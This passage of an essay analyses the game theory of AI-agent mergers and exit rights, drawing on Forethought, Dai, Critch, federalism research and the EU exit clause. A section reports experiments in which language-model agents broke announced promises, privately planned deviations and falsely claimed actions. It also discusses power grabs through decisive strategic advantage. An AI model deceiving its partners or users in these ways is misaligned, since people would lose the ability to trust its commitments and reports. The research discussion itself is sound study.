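| 150 for ten periods, then 95 | 0.90 |
| More than 130 in every period | No value is high enough |

The last row describes a member that gains lasting dominance by leaving. The threat of separation cannot deter this member, because it does better after separating. Patience can even make a member more likely to leave. Suppose a takeover lowers the leaver's payoff at first, so that it earns only 100 in the period when it leaves but 140 in every later period. Then only a patient member, with d above 0.75, would leave.

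Heitzig points out that the discount factor d combines the players' impatience, the time between decisions and the risk that the whole process breaks down. Agents that negotiate in seconds would have a d very close to 1. Their speed helps repetition deter defection if the leaver's gain builds up over time, since its partner can react before it has gained much. Speed does not help against a sudden seizure, because deciding twice as often halves the income at stake in each period but leaves the value of the hardware unchanged. The risk of breakdown also lowers d. Even if the members are perfectly patient, a 12% chance per period that the merger will end for some other reason gives a d of 0.88, which is just too low to deter a member from taking the 400.

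Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that repetition can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the single game, provided that another round is likely enough. But unconditional defection by everyone remains an equilibrium too, so repetition does not guarantee cooperation. The players must also not know which round will be the last. If A and B knew when their merger would end, neither would have a reason to stay in the final period. Neither would then have a reason to stay in the period before it, and so on back to the start.

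Tewolde and colleagues tested repetition and several alternatives on six language-model agents in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each agent to maximise its own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the agents averaged 0.07 in single games. With an 80% chance of another round against the same partner, the average rose to 0.59. It reached 0.70 when players could delegate their move to a mediator whose plan was public, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to their actions. The mediator is the closest of these to a merger, because a player that delegates gives up its move for that game.

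Once the researchers simulated a population in which users switched to better-performing models, repetition did nearly as well as the binding arrangements, and all three scored 0.99 or more. This supports the objection, at least for games in which no player can win enough in one round to escape retaliation.

Cooperation was much weaker, averaging 0.32 at best, when players changed partners every round, even though they could see how their new partners had behaved before. An agent that can leave one merger and quickly join another is closer to this case than to a long relationship with one partner.

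### Growing in step

If repetition fails when one defection can be decisive, the parties could try to prevent any defection from being decisive. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers this approach for rival powers such as the US and China. The two would agree on a division of resources and then grow in proportion, keeping the balance between them roughly the same. If either grew too fast or tried to take more than its share, the other would retaliate. The aim is to keep either side from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to take control whatever the others do.

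This works only if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single defection can be decisive, and both sides care enough about future cooperation. The table above shows why each condition matters. With the same temptation of 20 per period, the required d rises from 0.36 to 0.90 if cheating goes unnoticed for ten periods. If a single defection brings lasting dominance, no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

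Forethought compares the idea to the SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons, which relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, which kept both sides vulnerable and made defection less attractive. Similarly, two powers might each leave the other a way to disable its most dangerous capabilities. But Forethought warns that the balance could be too fragile, because one side might be able to build up the key technologies in secret. A side confident of taking most resources for itself would have a strong reason to defect, and sanctions or a bad reputation would do little to stop it.

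Growth in step suits powers that remain separate, but members of a full merger have pooled their resources and have no separate growth to balance. To use this method, each would have to keep enough strength outside the merger to punish a partner that left, giving up some of the gain from pooling. Alternatively, the merged agent could keep the share each member would receive on leaving too small to win with. But equal shares of hardware would not stop a member from leaving and winning if it had learned something far more valuable than the other had.

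Forethought also discusses gradual merging, in which two powers centralise overlapping functions until each depends on the other, as members of the European Union did with trade policy and currency. This dependence lowers what a member can earn alone. If it reduced the payoff for leaving first from 150 to 125, the only remaining risk would be that A or B left because it suspected the other was about to.

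### Unused rights and fair refunds

A right to leave is harmless if every member would prefer to stay in all circumstances and everyone knows it. But such members didn't need to bind themselves, because each would have kept the bargain anyway.

The right to leave harms members once they have to allow for some chance that a partner will use it. In the version where leaving first brings 125, a 10% suspicion that B will leave is not enough to make A leave, but it lowers the value of staying from 130 to 125. A would give up as much as 5 per period to be sure that B would stay. Even if no one uses the right, it can also increase what a member must be offered to stay, as it did when C bid for A. Some of these losses may be worth accepting because an exit protects a member whose partners exploit it.

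Letting members take out only what they put in wouldn't make free exit harmless, because the merger would have changed them. One might have shared a method that its partner can't be made to forget, or shut down a research programme that the merger had made redundant. Returning each member's hardware would reverse neither change. Heitzig's model excludes such changes because it keeps no record of agreements that have ended. Players who end a full agreement return to exactly the situation they were in before they signed it.

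Even a full refund would leave a reason to defect. Suppose A leaves first and has to pay B 15, which raises B from 80 to the 95 it would have had without the merger. A still keeps 135, more than the 130 it would get by staying. The payment would have to reach 20 to remove A's incentive to leave, and 50 to give B everything it expected from the merger.

### What language-model agents do with their promises

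Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language-model agents keep promises that nothing enforces. None involved a merger, but a member with a free right to leave is in a similar position to the agents tested.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models that they had publicly announced an action in a one-off game, then let them choose privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. They did so 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. The lower figure is more relevant to mergers, since the first member to leave reduces the group's total. But the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had made themselves.

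In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues ran ten-round games in which agents wrote a private plan, made an announcement and then acted. When all five players were copies of the same model, the share of broken announcements ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke one in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least, so a player gained nothing by doing less than the others. In the games with the highest rates, the agents had already written the deviation in their private plans more than 90% of the time.

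Repeating the games had mixed effects. In the diner's dilemma, Claude went from breaking every announcement in the first round to breaking 6% in the second, while GPT-5.2 kept breaking at least 90%. In a game where someone had to volunteer to take a loss, GPT-5.2 broke more announcements over time.

Broken announcements are also an imperfect sign of defection. In the diner's dilemma, five Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they soon stopped lying, but only because they began to announce truthfully that they would order the expensive dish.

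Agents can also abandon an agreement without deciding to cheat. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents bought resources from a shared pool for their private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before they bought separately, and both earned nothing if their combined purchases exceeded the supply. A language-model judge identified abandoned agreements in 17.1% of the 2,880 rounds, and in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents overdrew the pool.

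In some of these cases, an agent that had proposed a division worked out a new one from scratch, without referring to its proposal. In others, an agent dropped the agreed plan when it noticed a more rewarding option, which looks much more like giving in to temptation. Yao and colleagues mainly blame a failure to carry agreements into action, but they have not separated this from rational defection. Telling one pair of models everything about each other's projects only lowered the rate from 14.8% to 13.8%.

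An irrevocable merger would address both causes, because a single agent would make the purchases, with no second party to disappoint. It could still forget its own plan, as any of these models might. The figures therefore show that unenforced agreements between current models are unreliable, but not how much of the problem comes from the freedom to defect.

Some promises fail because the agent never had the means to keep them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, sent models 293 requests, such as setting a reminder for the next day. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do after replying, 45.9% of responses from four small open models promised something the model could not do or, less often, claimed it had done something it had not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did this in only 4.4% of responses, and usually said that it could not do what the user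 wanted.

These failures don't involve temptation, and partners could look for them before merging. Tang and colleagues point out that when an agent makes a promise, its tools and setup already determine whether it can keep it. They count it as a failure when an agent promises that somebody else will act but has no way to arrange it. An agent that promised that its principal would never withdraw from a merger would be making the same mistake, unless the principal had given up the power to withdraw.

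## Agreements to share risk before the winner is known

Some parties would merge mainly as insurance. None of them knows who will come out ahead, so they agree in advance to share whatever the winner gets. A free right to leave does more damage here than in the earlier examples, because the winner gains most by leaving just when the loser needs the agreement.

Forethought gives the example of such an agreement between the US and China, made before a period of very rapid AI progress. Each side controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will drop to 1. Each side thinks it has a 50% chance of winning. They could agree to split the 10,000 units equally, which would guarantee each side 5,000.

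The gamble also brings each side about 5,000 units on average, so a party that cared only about averages would gain nothing from the deal. Forethought assumes that both sides care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. A logarithmic utility function, u(r) = log₁₀(r), has this property.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a party would value as much as the gamble. Here, winning has a utility of log₁₀(10,000) = 4 and losing has a utility of log₁₀(1) = 0, so the gamble has an average utility of 2. Since log₁₀(100) = 2, the certainty equivalent is 100 units, and the even split is worth fifty times as much.

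The size of this gain depends heavily on how much the parties dislike risk. For example, if utility were the square root of resources, the gamble would be worth about 2,550 units, and the even split would be worth only twice as much.

### The winner leaves

Suppose the two powers merge on these terms but each remains free to leave. Each brings a research programme, and one of the two will turn out to produce the decisive technology. A member that leaves takes its programme with it.

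Once the result is known, the winner can have 5,000 units by staying or 10,000 by leaving, so it leaves and the loser gets 1. Before the result, each side therefore has an even chance of 10,000 or 1, just as it did without a merger, and the agreement is worth 100 to each. The right to leave cancels the whole gain from merging because a member uses it in the one situation the agreement is meant to cover.

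Some insurance arrangements can last without a binding agreement if the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, modelled two people whose incomes vary but always add up to the same total. In each period, either can give some income to the other, but neither can commit to future gifts. The richer person gives because they will certainly be poor again at some point and will then want help.

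In one of Kocherlakota's examples, one of two people receives 1 in each period and the other receives nothing, with even odds, and utility is the square root of consumption. Equal sharing gives each person a utility of about 0.71 per period. If the person who receives 1 refuses to share, that person gets a utility of 1 now but an average of only 0.5 in each later period, because the sharing ends. Equal sharing lasts only if the discount factor d is at least 0.59, so it fails in this example, where Kocherlakota sets d at 0.5.

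If the first draw settled everyone's income permanently, no value of d would be high enough. The same was true of the member in the earlier example that gained lasting dominance by leaving. The winner in Forethought's example is also in this position because it never expects to need the loser's help.

Less extreme arrangements can survive by giving the lucky member a larger share. In *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002) studied households that help each other through bad times but can stop at any point. A household that stops loses its future insurance and may face social penalties. In the most efficient arrangement, when a household with a good income would otherwise leave, its share rises just enough to make it indifferent between leaving and staying.

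This model predicted consumption in three Indian villages better than a model of full insurance did. It explained how a household's consumption responded to changes in its income, although wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. The two powers could not use the same method, because the winner can get all 10,000 units alone and no smaller share would persuade it to stay.

### When the odds change gradually

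The winner may emerge gradually. If one side's chance of winning is p, the smallest share it would accept in place of the gamble (its certainty equivalent) is 10^(4p) units, and the other side's is 10^(4(1 − p)). Forethought calls what remains of the 10,000 units after both shares are subtracted the surplus from a deal.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other side accepts | Surplus |
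|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The favourite prefers an even split to the gamble until its chance of winning passes about 92%. If it had only one chance to leave, it would stay at 90% and leave at 95%. But a member that can leave at any time can wait until it is sure of winning.

Forethought argues that the parties should sign as early as possible, because they should expect the surplus to shrink. Suppose the odds are even today, but tomorrow's news will make one side or the other a 90% favourite. The surplus will fall from 9,800 today to 6,016 tomorrow, whichever side the news favours. A side that is already ahead has some reason to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share for signing now.

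This argument assumes that the agreement binds. If members can leave freely, a member can sign now and decide whether to stay once it learns more, so signing early achieves nothing. The promise of a larger share is no more reliable, since it would come from resources that nobody has yet. An expiry date can also weaken the agreement, because both sides may race to be stronger when it ends.

### Making the winner pay

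Forethought's example can be extended, purely as an illustration, by requiring a member that leaves to pay T units to the other. The winner then keeps 10,000 − T and the loser has 1 + T. Before the result, the certainty equivalent for each side is

√((10,000 − T)(1 + T)).

| Payment T | Winner keeps | Loser has | Value to each side beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 9,990 | 11 | about 330 |
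| 100 | 9,900 | 101 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,001 | about 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,001 | about 5,000 |

A payment below 5,000 does not stop the winner from leaving, but it still insures the loser. If the payment T is 100, the winner gives up 1% of its resources and the loser ends up with about a hundred times what it would have without the payment. This payment raises the value of the agreement tenfold. Measured in utility, it recovers 59% of the gain from an even split, and a payment of 1,000 recovers 87%.

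The payment is hard to collect from a party that has just won. If each side thought the winner was only 50% likely to pay the 1,000, the agreement would be worth about 550 instead of 3,000.

The members could avoid this difficulty by paying in advance. Karaivanov (2026), in *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment*, modelled an insurer that holds part of a customer's income in escrow. The escrow makes up for the customer's inability to commit, in some cases well enough to allow full insurance. Prepayment does not help when the customer can hide income, which suggests it would not help much if a member of a merger could conceal a breakthrough.

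Life insurers use a similar method, charging customers partly in advance. Customers can drop a policy at any time, and those who stay healthy may find cheaper cover elsewhere, leaving the insurer with the sicker ones. Hendel and Lizzeri (2003), in *The Role of Commitment in Dynamic Contracts*, found that all the contracts in their data included some advance payment. Fewer customers dropped the contracts that charged more at the start. Those contracts also cost less over the whole period of cover, which Hendel and Lizzeri take as a sign that they retained more of the healthy customers.

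Two powers could prepay only a small part of what they might owe. Forethought notes that escrow cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet, and each side in its example has only 10 units today. A deposit of 10 would still raise the value of the agreement from 100 to about 330. But each side would then have nothing left to invest, and the deposit would have to be held where even a dominant winner could not seize it. A life insurer does not face this risk of seizure, because a customer who turns out to be healthy gains no power over the insurer.

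Forethought also considers ways to enforce the agreement after one side has won. Each power could install AI systems that would damage its own side if it broke the terms, and let the other inspect them. Alternatively, the two could build an impartial military force run by AI. In the past, any enforcer strong enough to be credible would have been worth capturing, but Forethought suggests that a jointly designed AI might be tamper-proof. Forethought is more hopeful than not that such methods could work, although each side might struggle to verify what the other's systems would do.

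A modest payment would be easier to enforce than an even split. The enforcer must threaten the winner with a loss of at least 5,000 units to secure an even split, but only slightly more than 1,000 to collect a payment of 1,000.

A reader of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, Forethought's summary of the argument, objected that powerful parties have often dishonoured earlier deals. In another discussion of the piece, a commenter proposed that the US and China build a single AI together, which would also solve enforcement. Another commenter would rather they agreed not to build such an AI until there was broad agreement on how to do it safely. The joint AI could enforce the deal only if it were a merger with no right to leave.

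### A lottery in place of a war

Parties can also share risk by drawing lots. In an example from Dai, countries A and B both know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 and that fighting would cost each $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the numbers. Each would have the same chance of winning as in a war and would save $1 trillion.

But if A loses the roll, it can still attack. Its overall chance of taking over B is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A would break the deal if it valued control of B at more than about $1.1 trillion. B's chance of staying independent falls from 10% to 1%, and B would rather fight at the outset if it valued its independence at more than $10 trillion. B could instead surrender in return for compensation for giving up its 10% chance of independence, but once A had taken over, it could seize the compensation too.

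Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. Dai's example helps show why. Two parties that cannot divide a prize can still divide the chances of winning it, provided the loser will accept the result.

Some AIs may agree to merge only if a random draw decides which goal the merged agent pursues. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Neither values a smaller share. An agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept a roughly even draw, but they would have to build an agent that carried out the result even when the losing goal was easier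 to reach. They would also have to deny the loser the right to leave, as in the earlier coin toss for cake.

### Weights that follow predictions

The two powers in Forethought's example agree about the odds and gain by sharing the risk. Members that disagree about the future can also gain by betting on it, and an efficient merged agent would settle such bets for them.

Dai's message includes a case where averaging the members' beliefs prevents a merger. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. Each attempt uses up resources worth 2, and each AI values the contents at 3. Acting alone, each AI would expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its own guess and would try it. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, expect 1.35 from it, and try neither. The AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

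In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved the rule mentioned earlier, that when members have different beliefs, an efficient agent judges each member's interests by that member's own beliefs and comes to favour the better predictor. An agent is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other plan would be better for one member without being worse for another. The agent multiplies each member's weight by the probability that the member had assigned to what the agent has since observed. If all members share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the agent maximises a fixed weighted average like the one in Dai's original proposal.

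*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

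Suppose the two start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's new weight is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and Bob's is 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. Alice gets everything. If a second prediction of the same kind went her way, her weight would rise to about 0.99.

Bob agreed to this plan, and it was a good bet by his own beliefs, but now that he has lost, he would like to leave. If a right to secede let him take half the cake, he would get 20 instead of nothing. Alice would do the same if the cake were green. Each would end up with half the cake whatever its colour, and the bet's gain of 7 for each of them would disappear. Here the loser leaves, while in the power-sharing example the winner does, but in each case the one who leaves is avoiding giving up what they had agreed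 to give up.

Critch and Russell think making such bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, provided the parties still uphold the contract once the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where principals keep some control over the system after building it. Critch also notes that the theorem doesn't account for what each party could get without a deal. This omission is more serious when members can secede, because they can compare the merger with their alternatives after every observation as well as at the start.

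How often members would want to leave for this reason depends on how much they disagree. Critch assumes that members know each other's beliefs but keep their own. AI agents that could share their evidence might have fewer disagreements to bet on, although a member might demand more weight in exchange for sharing what it knew.

The members could also set a minimum weight, so that no one lost enough to want to leave. But in the cake example, the robot cuts the cake in half whenever both weights are above one third. A minimum above that level would keep Bob in the merger but rule out the bet, and each would be back to 20.

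## When a right to leave makes a union trustworthy

Members that stay in a merger can do as much harm as members that leave. Once a weaker member has handed over its resources, stronger ones may use their influence over joint decisions to keep most of the gains. Even if they promise not to, the weaker member has little reason to believe a promise it cannot enforce, so it may refuse to join. Some political scientists argue that a right to leave solves this problem, because stronger members will treat a partner better if it can leave. Most of their evidence concerns federations of states, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

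### The case for banning secession

Few constitutions let a region leave. Sunstein (1991), in *Constitutionalism and Secession*, defended this omission by arguing that a constitution is a pre-commitment, in which the parties rule out in advance things they may later be tempted to do. A region with a legal right to secede could threaten to use it whenever a decision went against it. A did something similar in the earlier dispute with C, when it took 50 of AB's 60 units because C was willing to pay it to leave. Sunstein listed "blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation" among the dangers, and expected everyday political decisions to become harder to settle because much more would depend on them. He thought federalism, checks and balances, guaranteed civil rights and the courts would better protect regions with real grievances.

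How a written ban could stop a region that wants to leave is less obvious, since no higher power enforces it. *Constitutional Secession Clauses* (Chen and Ordeshook, 1994) answers this with a model of three regions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each region produces 10 alone, but the three produce 45 together, of which region 1 gets 9 and the others get 18 each. Region 1 would do better alone. If it tries to leave, regions 2 and 3 can force it to stay and cut its share to 6 for one period, but only if both take part, and each loses a little by doing so. If either refuses, the union dissolves and each region gets 10.

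Region 2 will take part if it expects region 3 to, because a small loss now saves a union that gives it 18 per period. If it expects region 3 to do nothing, it will do nothing either. Region 1 stays if it expects the others to act together and leaves if it doesn't. Both outcomes are stable, and a written clause can lead the regions to one of them. A ban on secession gives regions 2 and 3 a reason to expect each other's help, while a right to secede gives them a reason not to expect it. Chen and Ordeshook claim only that a clause could have this effect, since something else, such as religion, might coordinate the regions just as well.

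In this example, the ban works by trapping a region that would be better off alone. Chen and Ordeshook accept that no state should want a ban if it expects to be at a permanent disadvantage, because the ban would expose it to exploitation. They also admit that their model cannot explain why such a state would have joined.

### How the right can bring in a weaker member

Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, extended the model to cover the decision to join. Alone, state 1 produces π₁ per period and state 2 produces π₂. Together, the two states produce K(π₁ + π₂), where K is greater than 1. In each period, one state holds the majority and proposes how to divide the total. State 1, the stronger, holds the majority with probability p, which is at least one half.

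If the minority state rejects the proposal, the result is deadlock, and each state gets what it would produce alone minus a cost c. If the union includes a right to secede, the minority state can also leave for good. If it does, each state pays a one-time dissolution cost s and goes back to producing alone.

Suppose each state produces 50 alone, K is 1.2, c is 10, s is 5 and the discount factor d is 0.9. The union produces 120, which is 20 more than the two states would produce separately. Without a right to secede, the majority has to offer the minority only 40, the amount it would get from deadlock, and keeps 80. If p is 0.8, state 2 gets 40 in four periods out of five and 80 in the fifth, an average of 48. In symbols, its average is

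π₂ − c + (1 − p)T, where T = (K − 1)(π₁ + π₂) + 2c.

T is the two states' joint gain from avoiding deadlock, which is 40 here. State 2 would get 50 alone but only 40 in the union, so it refuses to join. Both states would be better off in a union with an even split, which would give each of them 60. But state 1 cannot credibly promise an even split, because state 2 will have to accept 40 once it has joined.

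Suppose the union includes a right to secede. If state 2 leaves when it is in the minority, it gets 45 at once and 50 in every later period. If it accepts 40 and stays, it can expect an average of only 48 in each later period, so it would rather leave. State 1 wants to keep the union, so it raises its offer to about 42.8, just enough to make state 2 stay.

State 2 now averages 50.2, so it has a reason to join. State 1 averages 69.8, well above the 50 it would get alone. It would prefer a union without the right to leave, which would give it 72, but state 2 would reject that. The union with the right to leave is the only one both states would accept, and neither state ever leaves.

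The right to leave changes nothing when power is balanced. If p is 0.5, the majority still offers only 40, but the minority state can expect to average 60 in later periods because it will hold the majority half the time. It would not give that up to get 50 outside the union, so the majority can ignore any threat to leave.

| State 1's chance of holding the majority | State 2's average without the right | State 2's average with the right | Union that state 2 will join |
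|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 60 | Either |
| 70% | 52 | 52 | Either |
| 80% | 48 | 50.2 | Only one with the right |
| 90% | 44 | 49.8 | Neither |

State 2 will join a union without the right to leave only if p is at most 1 − c/T, which is 0.75 here. With the right, it will join if p is below (T − c)/(T − c + s), or about 0.86. Above that level, state 1 is so dominant that even the right is not enough, because state 1 can exploit state 2 up to the cost of leaving. If leaving cost only 1, the upper limit would rise to 0.97. If it cost 10, as much as deadlock, the right would not persuade any state that would otherwise refuse.

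The right to leave is less necessary when the union is very productive. If K were 2, state 2 would join without it for any p up to about 0.92, because even a state that rarely held the majority would gain a lot when it did.

Leventoglu and colleagues assume that states ignore each other's past behaviour, partly because regional governments change over time. Under this assumption, a state can't build a reputation for refusing poor offers. Doing so might otherwise be easy, because a state that turns down 40 still gets 40 from the deadlock. AI agents with lasting goals and good records could respond to past behaviour more easily than governments do, so they might hold a stronger partner to a fair division without any right to leave.

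A more important assumption is that a state that leaves gets only what it would have produced without the union. In the earlier merger example, by contrast, A could earn 150 by leaving first and only 130 by staying. If only this assumption changed, so that the first state to leave got 70 in every later period and the other got 30, the two would produce 100 per period after separating, less than the union's 120. But the union would have to give them a total of about 140 per period to keep both in, which is more than it produces, so the right to secede would break up the union instead of making it possible.

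### The record of federations

Leventoglu and colleagues cite Burma and Ethiopia as examples of their argument. Before Burma became independent in 1948, representatives of its smaller ethnic groups said they would join a federation only if they could leave it, and the constitution included that right. In Ethiopia, which one group had long dominated, minorities secured a similar right in the 1994 constitution. These cases show that weaker groups ask for a right to leave, but they are poor evidence that the right protects those groups. Burma's army seized power in 1962 before any state had seceded under the constitution, and many scholars believe that Ethiopia's right cannot be used in practice.

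In *From Catalonia to California*, a study of constitutions from 1789 to 2015, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019) report that most countries that adopted a right to secede have broken up. This seems to support Sunstein, but the right may not have caused the break-ups. If weaker members demand it mainly where they distrust stronger ones, the countries that adopt it will often be fragile already. Ginsburg and Versteeg also find that constitutions with ambiguous clauses on secession allow separatist movements to win support, but bring more violence without improving the movements' chances of success. An ambiguous clause may therefore be worse than either a clear right or a clear ban.

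Exit rights are much more common in treaties than in federations. Leventoglu and colleagues cite a study that found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 international agreements. Sovereign states usually have to agree before a treaty binds them, and forcing one to stay is hard. Many federations, by contrast, began when a dominant power gave some autonomy to regions it already ruled, and those regions lacked the power to demand a right to leave. Some federations may also never have formed because weaker members doubted that the others would let them leave.

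### Why the EU added an exit right

The European Union drafted its exit right just before its largest expansion. Ten countries, most of them formerly communist, were due to join in 2004, and a convention met in 2002 and 2003 to draft a constitution for the EU. Voters in France and the Netherlands rejected the resulting treaty, but its exit clause survived as Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union. It lets a member leave even if it has not agreed terms with the others after two years. Huysmans (2019) argues in *Enlargement and exit* that the newcomers wanted the clause as protection against policy changes after they joined.

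The ten countries joining the EU had reason to worry. Their average income per head in 2003 was about €8,600, compared with €29,100 in the fifteen existing members, and they expected to benefit from EU farm subsidies and regional spending. The EU was also replacing unanimous decisions, which gave every member a veto, with weighted majority votes. The existing members would hold 87 of the 124 votes, one short of the number needed to pass a decision, so they could outvote nine of the newcomers by winning over the tenth.

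A veto would also have protected the newcomers, but it would have been worse for the existing members. A country with a veto can block any change it dislikes, while a threat to leave is believable only once the changes have made membership worse than independence. Huysmans concludes that a union's core members will prefer to offer a right to leave.

In *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems* (2018), Huysmans used amendments and speeches from the convention's records to classify the positions of 94 delegates. About a third supported an unconditional right to leave. Delegates from the nine poorest countries, all of them newcomers, were 54 percentage points more likely to support it than similar delegates from countries with middling incomes. The Estonian government's representative told the convention that the treaty would be very hard to defend at home without the clause.

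Delegates from the richest countries, including the UK and Denmark, were also 46 points more likely to support the right to leave, perhaps because they feared more regulation or immigration. Another 95 delegates had no recorded position. When Huysmans assumed they all supported the right, the effect for the poorest countries fell to 32 points.

In *A Very European Way Out*, Ganderson, Donati and colleagues (2024) point out exceptions to the division. Some delegates from the joining countries opposed the clause, and some from core countries and EU institutions supported it. They describe the clause as a safety valve, intended partly to answer critics who called the EU a prison. They say its design gave EU authorities control of the leaving process by default, and they see no evidence that it encouraged hostility to the EU or inspired Britain's 2016 vote to leave.

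The British case gives Sunstein's warning some support. Before the referendum, Prime Minister David Cameron won a concession on welfare payments to immigrants that would apply if Britain stayed. Huysmans suggests that the referendum may have been a deliberate gamble to extract such concessions. If so, the gamble failed, because voters chose to leave.

### Two islands

Saint Kitts and Nevis, a federation of two Caribbean islands, is closer to the model of a stronger and a weaker state. Nevis has 3 of the 11 seats in the federal parliament and often has no place in the governing coalition. Its negotiators expected this during the London talks on independence from Britain in 1982 and 1983, and they obtained a right to secede.

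In a 1998 referendum on Nevis, 62% of voters chose to leave the federation with Saint Kitts, but the constitution required two thirds. The federation is still together, and Huysmans suggests that the right to leave may be the reason, because it gives politicians on Saint Kitts a reason to limit policies that hurt Nevis. But the referendum suggests that they had not done enough to satisfy most voters on Nevis. The two-thirds rule kept Nevis in the federation that year, so the case supports a restricted right to leave better than a free one.

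### A fund that members can quit

Moloch DAO, a fund set up in 2019 to support work on the Ethereum blockchain, applies the same idea in software. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, keeps its members' money in a program that pays it out according to their votes. A majority could therefore steal from the minority by voting to pay the whole fund to itself.

Moloch protects the minority with a rule called ragequit, which lets a member give up its shares and take the matching fraction of the fund. The program waits a week after each vote before acting on the result, so members who lost can leave before any money is paid out. If six of ten equal members voted to take a fund of 100 for themselves, the other four could leave with 40. Members who voted for a proposal can't leave until the program has processed it, which stops them from approving an expense and then leaving before they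 pay their share.

The right to leave is credible because the program pays a departing member without anyone's permission. It also does limited damage, because the members have pooled only money and a departing member takes only its own share. But it makes the fund less reliable to outsiders, because anyone promised grants over several years could not be sure that enough money would remain to pay them.

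### Merging by mistake

Even equal partners who trust each other may want a way out, because they may have been wrong to merge. Forethought raises this concern about any far-reaching agreement made early in a period of very rapid AI progress. The people making it may not understand what they are giving up, or may act on moral views they later reject. Forethought compares them to children, whom the law prevents from taking on debt or signing long employment contracts.

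Another of its examples comes from Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave all citizens vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

Mergers of AI agents can also go wrong because an agent misunderstands what its principal wants. If the merger were irrevocable, the merged agent would keep pursuing the mistaken goal, and the principal would have no remedy.

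Forethought distinguishes mistakes of this kind from bad luck. In the earlier cake example, Bob lost a bet that was reasonable given his beliefs, and he has no complaint just because the cake was red. He would have a better one if he realised that he had reasoned poorly from the evidence he had at the time. A free right to leave would release him in both cases, so it could not correct mistakes without also cancelling the bets and insurance that made the merger worthwhile.

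The earlier merger example gives a rough idea of when a right to leave is worth its cost. Each member earned 130 per period in an irrevocable merger and 95 alone. With a free right to leave, each earned 115, because both had to pay for safeguards. Suppose a mistaken merger is worth only 60 to a member, and let e be the probability that the merger is a mistake. An irrevocable merger is then worth 130 − 70e on average. If the member could spot the mistake at once and leave, a merger with a right to leave would be worth 115 − 20e.

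The irrevocable merger is better as long as e is below 0.3. If a mistaken merger were worth nothing, the threshold would fall to about 0.14. If mistakes took a long time to discover, the threshold would rise, because the right to leave would help less.

Other safeguards could reduce the damage without letting members leave freely. Forethought suggests testing whether the parties understand a deal, letting an agreed judge void an ill-conceived one, and capping the share of future resources anyone can commit, perhaps at 10%. By analogy, a member that merged only a tenth of its resources would risk only that tenth, though it would also gain much less. The parties could also postpone some decisions. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be.

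### What would decide the matter for AI agents

Sunstein worried that members would threaten to break up a useful union, while Leventoglu and colleagues worried that strong members would exploit weak ones. Which danger is greater in a merger of AI agents depends largely on who controls the merged agent once it is running.

In the kind of merger Dai proposed, the members fix the weights in the joint goal beforehand, so no member ever holds a majority that it could use to reduce another's share. State 1 could not commit itself to an even split, but a merged agent with a fixed goal provides that commitment. A weaker member that has inspected the agent and trusts the inspection would gain little from a right to leave.

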